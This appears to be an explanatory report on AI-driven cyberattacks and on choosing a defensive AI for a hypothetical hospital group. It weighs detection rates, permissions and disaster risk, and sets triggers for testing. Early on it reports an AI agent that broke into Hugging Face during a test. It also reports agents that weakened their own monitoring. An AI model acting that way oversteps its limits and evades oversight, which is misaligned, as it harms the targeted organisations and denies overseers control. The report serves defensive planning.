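Many participants thought that existing capabilities could not cope with the attack, and that if a rogue AI was behind it, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so widely. The scenario specified that spread, so their pessimism does not apply to an AI caught early. To prepare, they prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, critical infrastructure that can withstand an attack, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

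The Hugging Face case shows that attribution can be slow even when everyone cooperates. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Without OpenAI's help, the search could have taken much longer. Schneier thinks the intrusion would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

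A plan can let defenders replace stolen passwords and disconnect infected machines immediately, whoever is responsible, but postpone any action aimed at another country until they know more.

The plans that followed the intrusion mostly concern stopping an AI on computers its operator controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, recommends giving every agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who has the authority to shut it down. That would address the failure on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but saw no need to. In August, OpenAI promised to isolate its tests better, restrict their internet access, monitor its models' reasoning more closely and run incident response from one centre. Its progress was still incomplete in October, when its systems did not automatically stop either of the two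 agents that had weakened their own monitoring.

Preparations for an AI that has spread across borders were at a much earlier stage. Vermeer's two AI defenders are concepts without designs, and he calls for research into alternatives. He considers it more important that governments and companies agree in advance how they would work together, so that each could act quickly on the networks and data centres it can reach.

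## A worked choice, and when to revise it

An invented hospital group expects 20 serious attacks a year, and each one that succeeds costs it $2 million. If the group's defensive AI failed badly, for example by erasing patient records at every hospital or giving an attacker control of the whole network, the group would lose $100 million. All figures for the group are illustrative.

A loss of $100 million is large but realistic. Parametrix (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest US companies an average of $44 million each, and airlines $143 million. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, mention a 2020 attack that cost one health system $67 million. Some ordinary attacks therefore cost far more than the $2 million average.

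### Comparing four systems

The group has already taken the services it doesn't need off the internet. The remaining job is to detect and contain intruders without interrupting care, and four systems are on the short list:

- **A** is a weak model that only advises. Staff carry out every action.
- **B** is a public frontier model with narrow permissions. It may block addresses and isolate laptops for a few hours, where a mistake costs little compared with waiting, but it has to ask before it touches a server.
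- **C** is the strongest model available to vetted defenders, with the same permissions as B.
- **D** is the same model as C with administrator's access everywhere and no need to ask.

The table gives the expected yearly cost of each in millions of dollars. "Routine harm" is the cost of false alarms and interrupted work, and *q* is C's unknown chance of causing a disaster in a year.

| System | Attacks stopped | Missed attacks | Routine harm | Chance of disaster | Expected cost of disaster | Total |
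|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4.0 | 0.1 | About 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| B | 97% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 97.5% | 1.0 | 0.2 | *q* | 100*q* | 1.2 + 100*q* |
| D | 98% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

D stops the most attacks but costs more than B. Its higher success rate saves $0.4 million a year compared with B, but its wide authority adds $0.1 million in routine harm and $0.9 million in expected losses from disaster. A cannot do much damage itself, but it lets through two attacks a year. B is cheaper than A as long as B's chance of disaster is below 2.7 per cent, so the group can reject A on cost without knowing that chance precisely.

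Choosing between B and C is harder. C saves $0.2 million in missed attacks and avoids B's $0.1 million of expected disaster, so it is cheaper only if 100*q* is less than 0.3, or *q* is below 0.3 per cent. In general, if two systems do the same routine harm, the stronger one is cheaper when

*q* < *q*<sub>B</sub> + (*P*<sub>C</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub>) × *nL* / *K*,

where *q*<sub>B</sub> is B's chance of disaster, the *P*s are the shares of attacks stopped, *n* is the number of attacks, *L* the loss from each success and *K* the cost of a disaster.

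Choosing the system that adds the least risk is a stricter rule. If the group requires a 95 per cent success rate, B and C both qualify and C's extra half point doesn't count, so the group chooses C only if its *q* is below 0.1 per cent. When *q* is between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the group chooses B although C is slightly cheaper. This mistake costs at most $0.2 million a year, a modest price for avoiding a risk that the group can't measure.

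### The same choice after attackers improve

Suppose attackers get better models, so that B now stops only 93 per cent of attacks and C stops 95 per cent. B's yearly cost rises to $3.1 million. C's rises to $2.2 million plus the expected cost of a disaster, so C is now cheaper if *q* is below 0.9 per cent. The group can accept a higher chance of disaster because C's advantage in stopping attacks has grown from half a percentage point to two, even though C is no safer than before.

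The rule works less well here. B no longer meets the 95 per cent requirement and C barely does, so the rule selects C over B whatever *q* is. If *q* were 2 per cent, C would cost $4.2 million a year, $1.1 million more than B. A required success rate therefore needs to be paired with a maximum chance of disaster. If no system meets both requirements, the group has to make the job easier.

That may be the best option anyway. Suppose moving more services behind a login page cuts the serious attacks from 20 a year to 12. B would then cost about $2 million a year, which is less than C would cost against 20 attacks, even if C could never cause a disaster.

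### Why *q* is so hard to measure

To be 95 per cent confident that *q* is below 0.3 per cent, the group would need about 1,000 years of operation without a disaster. A thousand hospital groups could collect that much experience in one year, but if they all used the same model, a single flaw could affect them all. A year without a disaster would then be closer to one observation than to a thousand. The model would also be out of date before there was enough evidence.

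Laboratory tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but they can't easily show how often it would happen in a real hospital, especially if the model recognises the test. B's 0.1 per cent is also a guess, although the comparison with A showed that B can tolerate a large error.

Even the difference in success rates is hard to confirm, because the group would need to stage roughly 17,000 attacks against each system to have a good chance of telling 97 per cent from 97.5. In the first year, then, it has little evidence that C is better and no good evidence that C is safe enough, so it should choose B.

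If the group later needs C's extra skill, it can make the decision less dependent on *q*, most reliably by reducing the cost of a disaster. If each hospital has a separate defender with its own accounts, so that one failure costs $20 million instead of $100 million, C is cheaper than B whenever *q* is below 1.1 per cent in the first year, or below 4.1 per cent after attackers improve. These limits hold only if a single attack can't take over all the defenders.

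The group can also divide a disaster into steps and test each one. Suppose C has a 20 per cent chance each year of attempting a seriously harmful action, the permissions fail to block 5 per cent of such attempts, and staff fail to stop 20 per cent of those that get through in time. Multiplying these gives a *q* of 0.2 per cent. The group can rehearse the last two steps hundreds of times with a person or a script playing the defender. But multiplying works only if the failures are independent. If a model skilled enough to get past the permissions is also better at escaping notice, as it may be, the true figure is higher.

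Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one. If C attempts forbidden actions five times as often as B in the same tests, C's *q* is unlikely to be as low as B's. The supplier can help by disclosing incidents and near misses from all its customers, since no single hospital group will see many.

Insurance is only a partial answer. Parametrix expected it to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, partly because policies had low payout limits.

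### Costs that fall on other people

The group's table includes only the group's own losses, but patients and neighbouring hospitals also suffer when an attack succeeds. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes a study by Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, who matched a database of attacks to records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent. If 30 such patients would otherwise have died, that means ten or eleven more deaths.

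When a hospital is attacked, other hospitals take in the patients it turns away. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego County for four weeks. Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 per cent, the median wait for a room rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360. The study had no comparison region, and visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack, so something else may explain part of the increase.

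It is less clear whether people die at the neighbouring hospitals as a result. In San Diego, the departments treated more than twice as many confirmed strokes as before without taking longer to scan the patients. An earlier version of the Medicare study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, found no evidence of higher mortality at neighbouring hospitals. It did find that attacks affected a quarter of US hospital markets between 2016 and 2021, although only about 4 per cent of hospitals were attacked.

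Counting harm to outsiders favours a stronger defender only if outsiders bear a larger share of the harm from ordinary attacks than from disasters the defender causes. Suppose each successful attack does $3 million of harm to outsiders, which raises its total cost from $2 million to $5 million. C's limit in the first year then rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. But a disaster caused by the defender would also hurt outsiders. If counting that harm made the disaster two and a half times as costly too, the limit would return to 0.3 per cent.

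### Losses that nobody can reverse

In an average, a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million also counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. The group could pay $1 million every year, but losing $100 million might close its hospitals permanently. D's 1 per cent chance of disaster each year becomes nearly 10 per cent over ten years, compared with 1 per cent for B over the same period. A group that could not survive a disaster should set the maximum chance it will accept before it compares average costs. A limit of 0.2 per cent a year would exclude D even if D stopped every attack.

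Choosing A out of caution about the defender would put patients at greater risk, though. Over ten years, A would let through about 20 attacks and B about six, and each could kill patients or permanently expose private records. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 316 kinds or instances of harm from 59 studies and from patients' and staff's posts on Reddit. The harms range from delayed stroke treatment to failed fetal monitoring. The posts are weak evidence of how common such harm is, but they include failures that the published studies rarely covered, such as electronic doors that kept staff from reaching patients.

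### What should trigger a change

The group should be quicker to remove permissions than to install a stronger model. Removing a permission takes minutes, and staff can restore it if the alarm proves false. A stronger model takes weeks to test and brings a new, unknown *q*.

| What the group observes | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The defender misses more staged attacks, although it had the right logs and permissions | Make the job easier if possible, otherwise test a stronger defender |
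| The defender misses attacks because it could not see the evidence | Give it the missing logs and keep the same model |
| A weaker system passes the same tests | Change to the weaker system if it adds less risk |
| False alarms cost more than the attacks that automatic action prevents | Require approval for that action |
| Testers hijack the defender, or it crosses a clearly stated limit | Remove permissions at once, then decide whether to replace the model |
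| Nobody has needed a permission for three months | Remove it, unless it is for emergencies |
| The defender tampers with its monitoring | Turn it off and rely on fixed rules and staff |

Fewer attacks can also justify a weaker defender. If the group's other measures cut serious attacks to one a year, A would cost $0.3 million and B $0.36 million, because B's routine harm and chance of disaster would outweigh its skill. The two cost the same at about 1.4 attacks a year.

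When the hospital group learns of a more dangerous model, it should test B before deciding whether to upgrade. It should stage attacks with the strongest model it can get and check whether B still stops enough of them. OpenAI gave this kind of warning in August 2026, before releasing Astra, when it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

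One new model can make a large difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve attacking real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy tasks, 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks.

### How often to retest

Several measurements suggest that a yearly test is too infrequent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The Decoder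 reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024. For general software tasks, AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from data collected by METR, which evaluates AI models.

If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 1.6-fold in three months and nearly sixfold in a year. That does not mean six times as many attacks will succeed. AISI's set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the newest models solved almost all of them, and no defender was trying to stop the models. The group can use the trend to decide when to test, but only its own tests can show how much protection it has lost.

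General ability is also rising faster than it used to. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Thirteen models set a new record between then and June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. Some led by less than half a point, so a full test after every record is unnecessary.

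Less capable attackers soon catch up. AISI estimated that the best open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skill, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

The right interval between tests depends on the cost of a test and the cost of delay. Suppose a full retest costs $50,000, and once a year, at an unpredictable time, attackers improve enough to reduce B from 97 to 93 per cent. If C has a *q* of 0.2 per cent, it would then cost $0.7 million a year less than B, or about $58,000 a month. On average, the group discovers the change half an interval after it happens.

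| Interval between full tests | Yearly cost of testing | Yearly cost of late discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $200,000 | $87,500 | $287,500 |
| 6 months | $100,000 | $175,000 | $275,000 |
| 12 months | $50,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |

The total is lowest when tests are about four and a half months apart, but it is almost as low at three or six months. A sensible schedule is a full test every six months and a smaller one halfway between, with extra tests after major news. The smaller test could use 200 staged attacks. The group would expect six misses if B still stopped 97 per cent of attacks and 14 if it stopped 93 per cent. If the group runs a full test whenever it counts 11 or more misses, it will notice a decline to 93 per cent about five times in six and raise a false alarm about once in 25 tests.

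The group also has to retest when the supplier updates the model, even if the name stays the same. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview that completed a simulated attack no model had finished before. The group must repeat the checks for harmful behaviour too before giving each new version any power.

Tests go out of date too. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's hardened network took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. The NCSC says risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. The hospital group should therefore repeat its tests with a new attacker, and keep some old attacks to compare results over time.

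### Whether upgrades provoke upgrades

If the group moves to C after attackers improve, and *q* is 0.2 per cent, its expected cost falls from $3.1 million to $2.4 million. Suppose attackers then respond with better tools until C also stops only 93 per cent. The cost rises to $3.2 million, slightly more than before the upgrade, and the chance of disaster has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. If attackers improved only because defenders did, everyone would be better off with an agreement not to upgrade. If they would have improved anyway, staying with B would leave the group further behind the attackers.

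One hospital group is too small to start such a race, since criminals who attack thousands of organisations won't develop a new tool because of one of them. They may attack a different hospital instead. The group's losses would then fall, but the region might be no safer, and the other hospital's patients could end up in the group's emergency departments.

When many defenders upgrade, attackers have more reason to respond, but much of the attackers' progress probably doesn't depend on those upgrades. Attackers use general models, as the spies used Claude in 2025, and developers are improving those models for all their customers. The timing of events in 2026 is also hard to read as a direct response to defenders. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since a Five Eyes warning in June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Attacks did rise that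 autumn, but they mostly used familiar weaknesses.

The danger of a race is greater between governments, because each may be unable to tell whether the other's flaw-finder is for repairing systems or breaking into them. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe and arm in response. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch" by speeding up AI for both attack and defence. The firm stands to profit from this, and it had to add an appendix with revised rankings after developers released new models, which suggests that a lead in this field may not last long.

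Some improvements, such as taking an old server off the internet or testing backups, give attackers nothing to copy and a rival government little to fear, because they can't be used to attack anyone. They also become more valuable as attackers improve. Cutting serious attacks from 20 a year to 12 saves the hospital group $1.1 million a year if B stops 93 per cent of them, and $1.6 million if B stops only 90 per cent.
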